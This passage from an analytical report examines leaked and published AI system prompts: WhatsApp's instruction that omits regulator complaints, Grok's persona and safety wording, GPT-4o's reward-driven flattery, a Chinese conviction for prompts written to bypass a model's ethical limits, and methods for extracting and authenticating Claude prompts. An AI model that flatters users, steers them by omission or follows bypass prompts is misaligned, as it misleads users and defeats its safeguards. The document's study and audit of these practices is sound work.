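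Breckman's explanation does not work for the regulator line, because WhatsApp wrote that line for people who had lost a phone, whether or not they had mentioned the law. Cornelißen argues that telling someone that a competent authority exists is not legal advice, and his argument is supported by WhatsApp's own policy, which gives every European user the same information. The other two instructions in the block have nothing to do with legal advice either, but they make sense as product support. Staff may be unable to delete accounts manually, and since WhatsApp ties an account to a phone number, a phone with a different number would not give access to the old account.

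WhatsApp may have had an innocent reason for the regulator line. Operators often add prohibitions after a chatbot does something they dislike, and this one may have been sending people to regulators over accounts that were about to expire anyway. WhatsApp has not offered that explanation. Either way, the line served the company's interests, because WhatsApp doesn't have to answer complaints that users never file. It is also a clear case of steering by omission, as in the airline example, because an answer about waiting periods could be accurate and still leave out the option of complaining to a regulator.

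### Untested answers and no known regulatory action

Nobody has published a test of whether the chatbot obeyed. Redact read the instructions but did not question the chatbot. Rijo writes that the notes "kept people from hearing about" their rights in the place they went for help, which goes further than the evidence. A transcript in which the chatbot did not mention a regulator would prove little, since a support chatbot might not mention one anyway. A proper test would compare the same chatbot with and without that block of instructions, and only WhatsApp could run it.

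No regulator appears to have announced any action over the hidden text by early December 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission would be the obvious one to act. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, describes recent discussions with large technology companies, but these were about AI agents, other personalised tools and the training of models.

If a regulator took up the case, WhatsApp might find the line about complaints easier to defend than the lines about deletion. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to inform people of their right to complain when it collects their data, and WhatsApp does so in its privacy policy. The law doesn't expressly require a chatbot to repeat this. But Article 12 requires companies to make it easier for people to exercise certain rights, including erasure. A regulator could ask whether WhatsApp met that duty if its chatbot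 told locked-out users to wait and never mentioned that they could request erasure. To find out, the regulator would need records of what the chatbot told people, which WhatsApp may have but outsiders do not.

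## Grok's personas, ChatGPT's flattery and a Shanghai conviction: instructions that affect safety

WhatsApp's hidden instructions could have deprived a customer of a chance to complain. Instructions can also put people at risk of physical or psychological harm, including people who have never used the product. The evidence ranges from character descriptions that xAI left exposed on Grok's website to a prompt that contributed to two developers' prison sentences.

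### The Grok personas

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that anyone could read the prompts for Grok's personas, the characters a user can choose to talk to, through the chatbot's website. The personas included a romantic anime girl called Ani, a therapist, a doctor and a conspiracy theorist. In the conspiracy theorist's prompt, xAI described it as "a crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and watches videos from Infowars, a broadcaster of conspiracy theories. xAI told it to say "extremely crazy things" and "sincerely believe" them and, according to 404 Media, to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* quotes the prompt for an "unhinged" comedian, in which xAI told the model to "COME UP WITH INSANE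 IDEAS" and gave crude sexual examples.

The text came from xAI's website, so the company almost certainly wrote it. It is less clear whether every persona was in use. Social Media Today described the conspiracist as still in development, but Grok's voice mode had offered a "Conspiracy" personality since February 2025, and the leaked prompt begins by describing the character's voice. xAI does not seem to have commented publicly on the leak.

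Someone who picks a persona labelled as a conspiracy theorist knows roughly what they will get, which makes this steering much less deceptive than a hidden instruction about Musk or a regulator. The more worrying instruction is "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." It would be harmless in a quiz, but in a character who insists that a cabal runs the world, it could prolong a conversation with a user who is already paranoid. The prompt is not evidence that this happened to anyone. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, classed the leak as an incident with real harm, but its automated note on 404 Media's article described only potential harm.

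Social Media Today worried more about Grok's conspiracist persona than about the personas that give medical and mental health advice. The doctor and therapist personas are arguably more worrying, because people might act on what they say.

Tests of the product show the danger better than the prompts do. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok's companions engaged in explicit erotic roleplay and that the app sent push notifications to continue sexual scenes. In long conversations, even companions built for teenagers began answering teen accounts with explicit content. A reader of the persona prompts could have guessed at the roleplay, but not at this change. When users mentioned self-harm, Grok directed them to help only in the most explicit cases.

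### "Girl", "teenage" and the image scandal of January 2026

In late December 2025, Grok began fulfilling many requests to alter photographs other people had posted on X. Users asked it to put women in transparent bikinis, and the results appeared in public. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and Fortune (2026) reports that 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a statistical model to estimate that Grok had produced just over three million sexualised images within days, according to The New York Times (2026).

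*Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Belanger's early January article in Ars Technica, found that xAI had last updated the safety instructions in its GitHub files two months earlier. xAI gave these instructions "the highest priority" and forbade Grok from helping with requests clearly intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It also told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage". It placed "no restrictions" on sexual fiction about adults, even if it was dark or violent.

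An unofficial copy of a Grok 4 prompt has the same wording and shows its context. The GitHub user pre63 posted it in *Safety Instructions*, last updated on 9 December 2025. The line about girls is one of two examples of good intent, and the other is that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent. The copy's ban on child sexual abuse material extends to fictional depictions.

Belanger's headline goes a little further than the text. xAI told Grok that the words "teenage" and "girl" alone do not establish anyone's age, not that it should trust people who want pictures of underage girls. The statement is true, since many people call adult women girls, but it is hard to defend as a safety rule. Five of the seven teenage years come before 18, so "teenage" usually does mean underage. An operator worried about needless refusals could have told Grok to presume good intent for everything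 except sexual requests.

Most of the public anger concerned real women, but the list of banned activities in pre63's copy of the prompt, which includes phishing, weapons, drugs and attacks on power grids, doesn't mention sexual images of real adults made without their consent. xAI also told Grok not to "enforce additional content policies". Lin and colleagues list that sentence and the one about adult fiction as examples of instructions that work against users. The permission for adult fiction doesn't strictly cover a photograph of a real woman, but nothing on the list of banned activities forbids altering one.

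None of this shows that the instructions caused the images. pre63's copy is for the Grok 4 chat assistant, while the @grok account has its own system prompt, and an image generator may never receive the chatbot's instructions. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards to AI firms, told Belanger that an innocent request could go wrong because of training. If a model has learned to associate swimming lessons with children and the word "model" with revealing clothes, a request for "a girl model taking swimming lessons" could combine the two. Georges recommended separate programs to check both the request and the finished picture, since the generator cannot be relied on to check them itself.

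xAI's ban on child sexual abuse material was in force when Grok made the images of apparent minors, or at least it was in the published file. This illustrates an argument from Tech Policy Press, that people who treat system prompts as the main evidence of safety confuse written instructions with how a system performs. The article recommends testing what the system produces. A prohibition in a prompt is evidence that an operator thought about a danger, and very little evidence that it dealt with it.

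xAI answered Fortune with an automated message, and X declined to comment to Belanger. X's safety account had threatened to suspend users who made illegal content and report them to the police. The admission that there had been "lapses in safeguards" came from Grok, which cannot speak for the company. In mid-January X announced technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It did not present these as a change to Grok's instructions, and the public GitHub files apparently stayed as they were.

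Responsibility for this wording is easier to assign than for the lines about Musk or South Africa, because xAI published the text itself and never blamed a rogue employee. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, also suggests a deliberate policy. It found that xAI embraced sexual material as part of a push for more users and ignored internal warnings. In spring 2025 the company asked members of its human data team to sign a waiver agreeing to work with such content.

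### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 a leaked prompt led to a mistaken explanation of a safety problem at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on 27 April that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

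Pliny, the extractor behind the CL4R1T4S collection, had obtained the prompt from before and after the change, and Willison published a comparison. In the old version, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over a conversation and to "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI removed that passage in the new version and told the model to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

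OpenAI said that the old line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the flattery, and other observers pointed out that it had been in the prompt for much longer than the flattery had been a problem. Willison, who had at first presented the line as the cause, then corrected his post. His explanation had seemed plausible because a model that tries to match an excited user's vibe might well call a bad idea brilliant. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, had also encouraged it by writing that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects".

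OpenAI traced the fault to training in a longer account on 2 May. In part of a chatbot's training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

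Training of this kind changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, but adds nothing to the prompt. Someone who extracted ChatGPT's instructions on 23 April and again on 26 April could have found the same line about the user's vibe both times, even though the answers were very different. Even a perfect copy of the prompt would not have contained the cause, and a reader looking for it there would probably have blamed the most suspicious sentence.

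The old line could still have increased the flattery, since a model already inclined to flatter might do it more when told to mirror the user. OpenAI has not published the test that would settle this, which is to run both the old and new models with each prompt and compare the results. It did say that the new prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback was complete. So the wording could affect the flattery even though it had not caused it, and the fact that changing a prompt reduces a problem is poor evidence that the old prompt caused it.

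OpenAI accepted responsibility and said that flattery could raise safety concerns over mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot and risky behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update after its automated evaluations and small trials with users looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

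### The Shanghai companion app

Outsiders could only argue about what xAI and OpenAI had intended, but Shanghai police arrested the people who wrote the prompt for Alien Chat, a Chinese app that offered intimate conversation with AI characters. According to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the developers began work in May 2023, connected the app to an overseas language model and released it in June. It gained about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and took in more than 3.6 million yuan (roughly $500,000) in membership fees. Police detained the developers in April 2024 after a user reported the app.

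In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted two defendants of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Investigators had randomly sampled 150 paying users, whose records contained 12,495 chats. An official appraisal found 3,618 of these chats (about 29%) obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

The court found that the defendants had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model, as translated in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The newspaper quotes part of the prompt, which it got from Zhou Xiaoyang, the main defendant's lawyer. In it, the developers told the model that "graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected."

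Zhou argued that his client had edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. That claim is hard to square with the line, which names explicit sexual content. Zhou's stronger argument was that the foreign models available at the time were prone to pornographic answers anyway, which he said technical experts had supported in their testimony. If so, the app might have produced many of the same chats without the line. The sample doesn't show how much of the app's output was due to the prompt, and none of the news reports mentions a test with the line removed.

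The main legal dispute was whether the developers had "produced" obscene material, and the authorities changed their position several times. Police detained the main defendant for producing it. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating it, and for illegally using information networks, but then indicted him only for disseminating it. The trial court ruled that it was production, and its finding about the prompts was a main reason, according to the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers supply a tool and at most help users to generate pornography. Since nobody had charged the users, Yan questioned why people who had only helped them should go to prison.

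Both defendants appealed. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the case on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it, partly to consider whether experts should explain the technology. It held a second hearing on 21 May. Its final judgment, on 3 December, changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material for profit but left both sentences unchanged. Reporters learned the result from a defendant's family and from Zhou, and the news reports do not give the court's reasons. The court presumably accepted that writing the prompt could be part of making the material, since it kept "producing" in the offence.

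A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, explained that reasoning more fully in a similar case. 法治日报's *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Legal Daily, describes six people who rewrote system prompts, set up sexual characters and sold access to a chatbot that also generated images. The court sentenced them to between three years and one month and three years and ten months in prison, and none appealed. They had argued that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants real control over the output. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that the original model had filters against such content and was not in itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had turned it into one by repeatedly rewriting the prompts and probing for weaknesses.

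Lin and colleagues, writing before the appeal judgment, read the Shanghai ruling too broadly when they concluded that it "established that legal responsibility flows to whoever controls the system prompt." Both courts applied a law against making obscene material for money, and both had thousands of obscene outputs and records of payment as well as the prompts. Chinese judgments also do not generally bind other courts.

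### Similar wording, different consequences

The line from Alien Chat resembles xAI's instruction to Grok that adult fiction had no restrictions. xAI published its instruction on GitHub, while the Shanghai developers went to prison for their product. Differences in law explain much of the contrast. China punishes the commercial production of obscene material even in private chats, while sexual fiction for adults is generally legal in the United States. The prompts show that both operators were willing to have their products write explicit material, but not whether doing so was a crime.

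The companies also differed in how much of the product they controlled. Because the Shanghai developers had not built their model, the prompt was one of the few places where they could change its behaviour, and a court had good reason to examine it first when assessing their contribution. They could also blame the company that trained the model, as Zhou did. OpenAI and xAI both trained their models and wrote the instructions, so they are responsible for a harmful answer whichever part caused it. But a leaked prompt is less useful for finding the cause in their products, because the fault may be in training data, reward scores or filters that only the company can examine.

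## Claude: checking leaked text against what Anthropic publishes

Any argument about how an instruction affected a product assumes that the product received it. Outsiders can check this better for Claude than for most chatbots, because volunteers extract its system prompts and Anthropic also publishes its own copies. Comparing the two is one way to authenticate a leaked text, which means establishing that it is the full text the product received at a known date.

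### What Anthropic publishes and what it omits

Anthropic posts the prompts for Claude's website and apps in its developer documentation. When it revises a model's prompt, it adds a new dated entry and keeps the old one, so readers can track changes to political instructions from one week to the next. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one model's page, has entries from shortly before and after the US midterm elections of 3 November. In the 30 October entry, Anthropic told Claude not to answer a question about voting by pointing people to the candidate or party associated with their personal characteristics. By 9 November, Anthropic had reworded that rule and added a paragraph on helping people choose. Claude could now name a candidate who fitted a user's stated views, but it could not name a party or fill out anyone's ballot.

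The archive also contains commercial and legal instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics. News had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic for training on lyrics, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. He is probably right, although the timing is his only evidence.

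The archive is far from complete. Anthropic says on the index page, *System prompts*, that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is turned on. A differently worded copy of the page lacks this explanation, so its readers could easily have assumed that the published prompt applied to every chat.

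The largest omission is the tool descriptions. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of them and got a list of 23 tools (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). Most were for tasks such as searching the web or checking the weather, but one was named "recommend_claude_apps". Claude presumably has instructions on when to recommend Anthropic's other products, but there is no published text to check them against.

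Anthropic also leaves out instructions for particular features. In the published prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. That passage is missing from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rule. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described detailed rules and attributed them to a separate block that Anthropic adds when the feature is on. A model can be wrong about its own input, but this account fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

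Anthropic does not publish prompts for Claude Code, its coding tool, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The prompts it does publish do not apply when developers use Claude through its developer interface. When Willison used that interface to ask Claude Opus 4 what model it was, it identified itself only as Claude, made by Anthropic, without the product details that the chat prompt supplies.

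### Five matched pairs

*Configuration, Not Conscience* compares the published prompt for each of five models with a leaked file for the same model. Its main measure is containment, here the share of the published text's five-word sequences that appear word for word in the leaked file.

| Claude model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked file | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
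| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

For four of the pairs, containment is between 76% and 94%, which is far too high for the leaked files to be inventions. The fifth, Sonnet 4.6, is harder to interpret because small edits lower containment sharply. A ten-word sentence has six five-word sequences, and changing its fifth word alters five of them. If a leaked copy differed from the published text in one word out of every eight, evenly spread, containment would be 37.5%, almost exactly the figure for Sonnet 4.6. Containment would be about the same if the leaked file were missing about three-fifths of the published text. The researchers call the pair an outlier and do not explain it. Someone may have extracted a version of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't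 publish.

Even a high score authenticates only the part of a leaked file that Anthropic has also published. The other 17,000 or so words have no official counterpart. If the model recited the published part accurately, it is reasonable to trust the rest somewhat more. That reasoning fails if a model with web access copied the published part from Anthropic's page, or if a forger pasted it into a file and made up the rest. A leak that appeared before Anthropic published its version would not have this weakness.

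The researchers also sorted each text's paragraphs by subject, using keywords. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the classified words in the published prompts and only 8.9% in the leaked files. It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic shows the public a much more safety-minded Claude than the one it runs. But the leaked files are more than six times as long, and multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives a different picture:

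- Published prompts: 34.5% of 3,080 words is about 1,060 words on safety.
- Leaked files: 8.9% of 20,215 words is about 1,800 words on safety.

The leaked files therefore contain roughly 70% more safety text than the published ones. Safety text's share falls because text about tools and procedures grows much faster, from about 530 words to about 11,600. These figures are rough, partly because they come from multiplying averages and partly because the sorting was unreliable. In a trial on 48 paragraphs, the classifier got 35 right, including only four of the six it had labelled as safety policy. But an increase in safety text makes sense, because most of the leaked files include nearly all of the published safety rules, and any safety text in the unpublished part adds to the total.

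Word counts are a poor guide to how a prompt steers a model. An instruction to favour one company's products could fit in a single sentence, and a classifier like this one might label it as tool text.

### The 950,000-character leak

凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (November 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that Pliny had posted 953,659 characters of instructions for Claude Fable 5.2 just over two hours after the model's release. The prompt that Anthropic published the same day had 31,881 characters. The article concluded that the company had published less than 3.4% of the instructions.

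That comparison is misleading. According to the article, Pliny got the text from Claude Code, whereas Anthropic's published prompt is for the chat apps, so the short text is not an extract from the long one. The leaked file also includes about 330,000 characters on 128 tools, as well as 44 "skills", which are packaged instructions for jobs such as booking a restaurant by phone. *Configuration, Not Conscience* excludes the documentation bundled with Claude Code because it describes the agent's tools and isn't its system prompt. Others would include it, since the model may read it. The size of a leaked prompt depends a great deal on what the person who extracted it chose to count.

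### Changes between versions

Leaked files are even less reliable as a record of change. The same study measured turnover, defined as the words added plus the words removed between one version of a prompt and the next. Between published versions, turnover averaged 1,319 words for Claude's Sonnet models and 1,424 for its Opus models. Between successive leaked Claude prompts in CL4R1T4S, it averaged 15,049.

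The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 suggests why. Anthropic's published prompt grew by 859 words, while the leaked file gained 16,946 words and lost 9,959. More than 10,000 of the added words concerned tools, yet Willison, who looked at Claude's tools that week, did not believe the list had changed since Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that the later extraction captured tool descriptions that the earlier one had missed. Anthropic could also have rewritten the descriptions without changing the list, and the parts of the prompt it doesn't publish may well change faster than the parts it does. The researchers take the safer view that the differences between the leaked files show that the leaks are unstable, not that the product changed.

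A published prompt can be misdated too. On 9 August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the notice about US export controls in Claude Opus 5's prompt, but Anthropic's own entry for 24 July already contains it, as do the entries for 30 October and 9 November. Anyone relying on Willison's post might think Anthropic added the notice in August.

Without the notice, Claude might have denied that Anthropic had suspended two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and to describe the controls fairly, without personal opinions. Anthropic also uses the notice to refer users to its statement, which is a mild form of steering, but tells Claude to look for newer information whenever it can search. Most of the notice is a factual correction, but a screenshot showing only the line about not denying the suspension would make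 it look much more sinister.

Dates on GitHub need similar care. Willison keeps a copy of Anthropic's prompts on GitHub, and his software back-dates the commits to match Anthropic's entries. This makes versions easy to compare, and he explains the method openly, but the commit dates do not show when anyone captured the text. In a volunteer collection, the commit date may only show when somebody uploaded a file they had extracted weeks before.

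### Repeated extraction and the "soul document"

Most leaked prompts have no published counterpart, so collectors rely on other checks, most often extracting the text again. Maintainers of the collections told Lin and colleagues that they run several extractions in separate chats and look for consistent results. A model's output is partly random, so instructions it invents tend to vary between attempts, while text it copies from its input stays the same. Willison used this check on ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025 and got the same prompt after asking in several ways.

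A stricter version of the check is to ask the model about a detail that the question doesn't give away. In August 2025 Tommy Hughes extracted what appeared to be hidden instructions for GPT-5, including a line that set "oververbosity" to 3. Willison then asked GPT-5, through OpenAI's developer interface, what its oververbosity setting was. The reply gave it as about 3 out of 10, although he had not mentioned the number.

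Repeated extraction does little to reveal gaps, because copies that all omit the same passage will still agree with one another. They will also agree if the model keeps finding the same public copy through web search, as Grok 4 Heavy may have done. *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), an unverified copy of the Fable 5 prompt that a user posted on the day of the model's release, is therefore unusually helpful in opening with a note that it summarises the technical definitions of about 20 tools.

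Another weakness is that a model can consistently reproduce text from its training, which can then be mistaken for its system prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 and sometimes got a section called "soul_overview". He suspected that the model had made it up, so he regenerated the answer ten times, and the text came back almost unchanged. By the usual standard, it would have counted as part of the system prompt, but it was a training text, known as the "soul document".

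Amanda Askell confirmed the document for Anthropic. She said that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but that most were faithful to the original. Employees had been calling the document the "soul doc", and the model had evidently learned the name.

Consistent wording therefore shows that a model got the text from somewhere, which could be its prompt, its training or a search result. Querying the model through its developer interface with no system prompt can help separate the first two. If it still reproduces the text, the source is probably training. This isn't conclusive, because a company can add hidden instructions to developer requests too, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

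An edit to Claude's chat prompt affects only that product, but a document used in training influences the model wherever developers deploy it. That includes products whose operators write their own prompts, and Anthropic can't remove the influence by editing a prompt.

### Agreement between collections

Lin and colleagues also checked whether other collections had the same text. They measured agreement with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides the result by the combined length of the two texts:

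overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of text A + length of text B)

If one copy of a prompt has 100 characters, another has 60, and 50 characters match, the overlap is 2 × 50 ÷ 160, or 62.5%. Even if all 60 characters of the shorter copy appeared in the longer one, the overlap would be only 75%, although the shorter copy's containment would be 100%.

The measure therefore gives a lower score when two texts differ in length, even if both are genuine. Lin and colleagues' copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had about 102,000 characters, while a copy in another collection had 237,000 because it included full tool definitions. Even if every character of the shorter copy had matched, the overlap would have been about 60%.

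Of the 88 prompts in the study, 50 had a counterpart for the same product in at least one of the other five collections. For each of these, the researchers kept the highest overlap. It exceeded 70% for 22 prompts and 90% for 12, and eight were practically identical to their counterparts. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection, so the evidence for their authenticity comes from the maintainers' own checks.

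Lin and colleagues argue that low overlap does not indicate a fake, since collections record different amounts of tool text and capture prompts on different dates. Their GPT-5 prompt, for example, overlapped with its counterpart by only 26.1%. This is reasonable, but it means that a low score can't be evidence against a prompt. They also write that high overlap between independently maintained collections confirms that nobody fabricated the text. This goes too far, because independently maintained collections may not contain independent extractions. All these collections are public, and contributors can copy from one another or from the same post on X, so a fake that spread this way would score close to 100%.

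The eight near-identical pairs are the hardest to interpret because two people who extract a short prompt on the same day could well get identical text, but one person could also have copied the other's file. Original chat transcripts or extraction dates earlier than the first public copy would suggest separate work. Shared typing errors or identical cut-off points would suggest copying.

High overlap with a published prompt doesn't establish which product a leaked text belongs to. *Configuration, Not Conscience* reports that the prompts for an Opus model and a Sonnet model from the same day can be almost identical, and that its software had to be stopped from treating such pairs as duplicates. If someone labeled one of these prompts with the other model's name, it would still closely match the prompt published under that name.

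### Company statements, intercepted traffic and archives

A company can settle whether a leaked text is real, but its statements usually cover less than people assume. xAI acknowledged Grok's May 2025 instruction without releasing the wording. Askell confirmed the soul document in general but not each sentence that Weiss recovered. Companies also have reasons to be selective, since a full confirmation may draw attention to lines nobody had noticed. A company's silence is weak evidence either way.

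When software runs on the user's own computer, the user can read its prompt without asking the model for it. In June 2025 the programmer Mario Zechner released claude-trace, a tool that records what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. Willison used it to read the instructions and tool descriptions. Later that year he intercepted the prompt again and found an instruction for Claude Code to consult Anthropic's documentation when users asked about its features. The log can also record the time, but it doesn't include anything Anthropic adds after the request reaches its servers.

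Archived web pages are similarly strong evidence for the few prompts that operators expose online, as in the WhatsApp case, although they don't show when the operator wrote the text.

### Prompt Detective

A different approach is to test whether a product behaves as if it had a particular prompt. Levin and colleagues proposed such a test, Prompt Detective, in 2025, originally to catch companies using someone else's proprietary prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains the procedure. The tester needs the suspected prompt and, ideally, access to the model the product uses.

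1. The tester puts a set of questions to the product, several times each, and then puts the same questions to the model with the suspected prompt.
2. A program converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the embeddings in each of the two groups.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction.
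4. For each question, it mixes the answers from both groups, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
5. It counts how often a random split produces a similarity as low as the original one, or lower.

Suppose the program makes 1,000 random splits and only 12 of them have a similarity as low as the original. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (1.2%, below the usual threshold of 5%), so the tester concludes that the prompts are different. If 300 splits had been that low, the result would have been "insufficient evidence". Prompt Detective can therefore help show that a leaked text is false, but it can't confirm that one is genuine, because two different prompts can lead to very similar answers.

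The test may also reject a genuine prompt. Claude's published prompt could fail in a chat with web search turned on, because Anthropic uses a different version there. A newer model or extra tool instructions could have the same effect.

Kröger and Barkett adapted the method to monitor a single product for ideological steering. They wrote pairs of short system prompts, one neutral and one with an added belief, and checked whether the test could distinguish the answers. With Claude Sonnet 4, it detected 76 of 77 religious prompts and 61 of 62 that made the model believe a conspiracy theory. It raised one false alarm among 23 unchanged pairs in the religious experiment and one among 38 in the conspiracy experiment. The conspiracy result is more impressive because those prompts included an instruction not to mention the beliefs, and the questions were about politics in general. In another experiment,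 which used Grok 4's much longer real prompt, the test classified all 50 pairs correctly.

These were favourable conditions, because a model that has adopted a religion or a conspiracy theory will answer many questions differently. WhatsApp's line about regulators would have affected only conversations about deleting an account, so a tester who didn't ask about that would have missed it. Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. At a 5% threshold, someone who tests an unchanged product every day should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have triggered an alarm in April 2025, but the problem came from its training.

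### Ranking the evidence

From weakest to strongest, the evidence for a leaked prompt can be ranked roughly as follows:

1. **A single screenshot.** Anyone can edit an image, and even an unedited one may show text that the model invented.
2. **A link to the full conversation.** This makes forgery harder and shows how the person asked, but the model may still have made up its answer.
3. **The same wording from several fresh chats with web search off.** Invention becomes unlikely. The text could still have gaps or come from training.
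4. **Matching text from people who extracted it separately.** This is much more persuasive if each of them did so before any copy was public.
5. **Text from the operator's own software or website, with a dated log or archived copy.** No model had to recite it, but the operator may have added other instructions elsewhere.
6. **A dated prompt that the operator publishes.** Its origin is not in doubt, but the operator decides what to leave out.
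7. **A dated copy from the product itself, with wording that the operator has confirmed.** WhatsApp's hidden instructions come closest, although the company confirmed what they were for and not how long the chatbot had been using them.

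## Two audits of large collections of leaked prompts

The Grok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT prompts attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to what operators normally write. In 2026 two research teams studied the volunteer collections to see what is typical. Lin and colleagues, who published in July, judged individual instructions by whether they help or harm users. *Configuration, Not Conscience*, based on files collected in June and July, measured how much of the text deals with each subject.

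### How AISPA labels an instruction

Lin and colleagues took the prompts of 88 products from six GitHub collections and judged them under a scheme called AISPA, short for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance. It has eight dimensions, each of which the researchers tie to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

- identity transparency, or whether the model admits to being an AI;
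- truthfulness, including honesty about what the model doesn't know;
- privacy and data protection;
- the safety of actions, such as running commands or changing files;
- user agency, which covers manipulation and emotional dependency;
- the handling of unsafe requests;
- harm prevention, including referral to professional help;
- fairness, inclusion and neutrality.

AISPA analyzes prompts passage by passage, and a passage is usually one sentence. It ignores "core logic", meaning instructions the product needs in order to work. Every other relevant passage gets a label of +1 (protective) or −1 (problematic) in each dimension it relates to, so one sentence can get several labels.

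Suppose an operator tells a model to save the user's preferences with a memory tool, "but never store private or sensitive information in memory". The first half is core logic, so AISPA skips it. The second half counts as +1 for privacy because it protects personal data and the product would still work without it.

One of the study's problematic examples matches a rule in the prompt for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. CypherpunkSamurai's *Kiro AI System Prompt*, a copy posted on GitHub and dated July 2025, shows the rule in context. Amazon told Kiro never to discuss "sensitive, personal, or emotional topics" and, if users persisted, to refuse and "NOT offer guidance or support". Kiro could write code without this rule, so it isn't core logic. Its label is −1 for harm prevention because a model that obeyed it would not direct a programmer who mentioned suicidal thoughts to help.

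Amazon presumably, and reasonably, wanted to stop a coding tool from acting as a therapist. One more sentence about helplines would have met most of the objection. In the same list, Amazon told Kiro to replace personal data in code examples with placeholders and to decline requests for malicious code, and both rules would probably count as protective.

The labelling took three rounds. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once per dimension and proposed labels with short reasons. The researchers told it to include doubtful cases, since people would check its work. Then six trained annotators, each with a different share of the prompts, accepted, rejected or changed the proposals and added passages that Claude had missed. Finally, three experts met to settle the labels. They had to agree unanimously to keep a problematic label, but not a protective one, because a false problematic label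 could unjustly damage a product's reputation.

### Few problematic instructions, in many products

Of the 88 products, 34 (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. All except one had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had them in all eight dimensions, and 14 of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Protective instructions were least common for privacy and requests for unsafe content, appearing in only about 60% of products.

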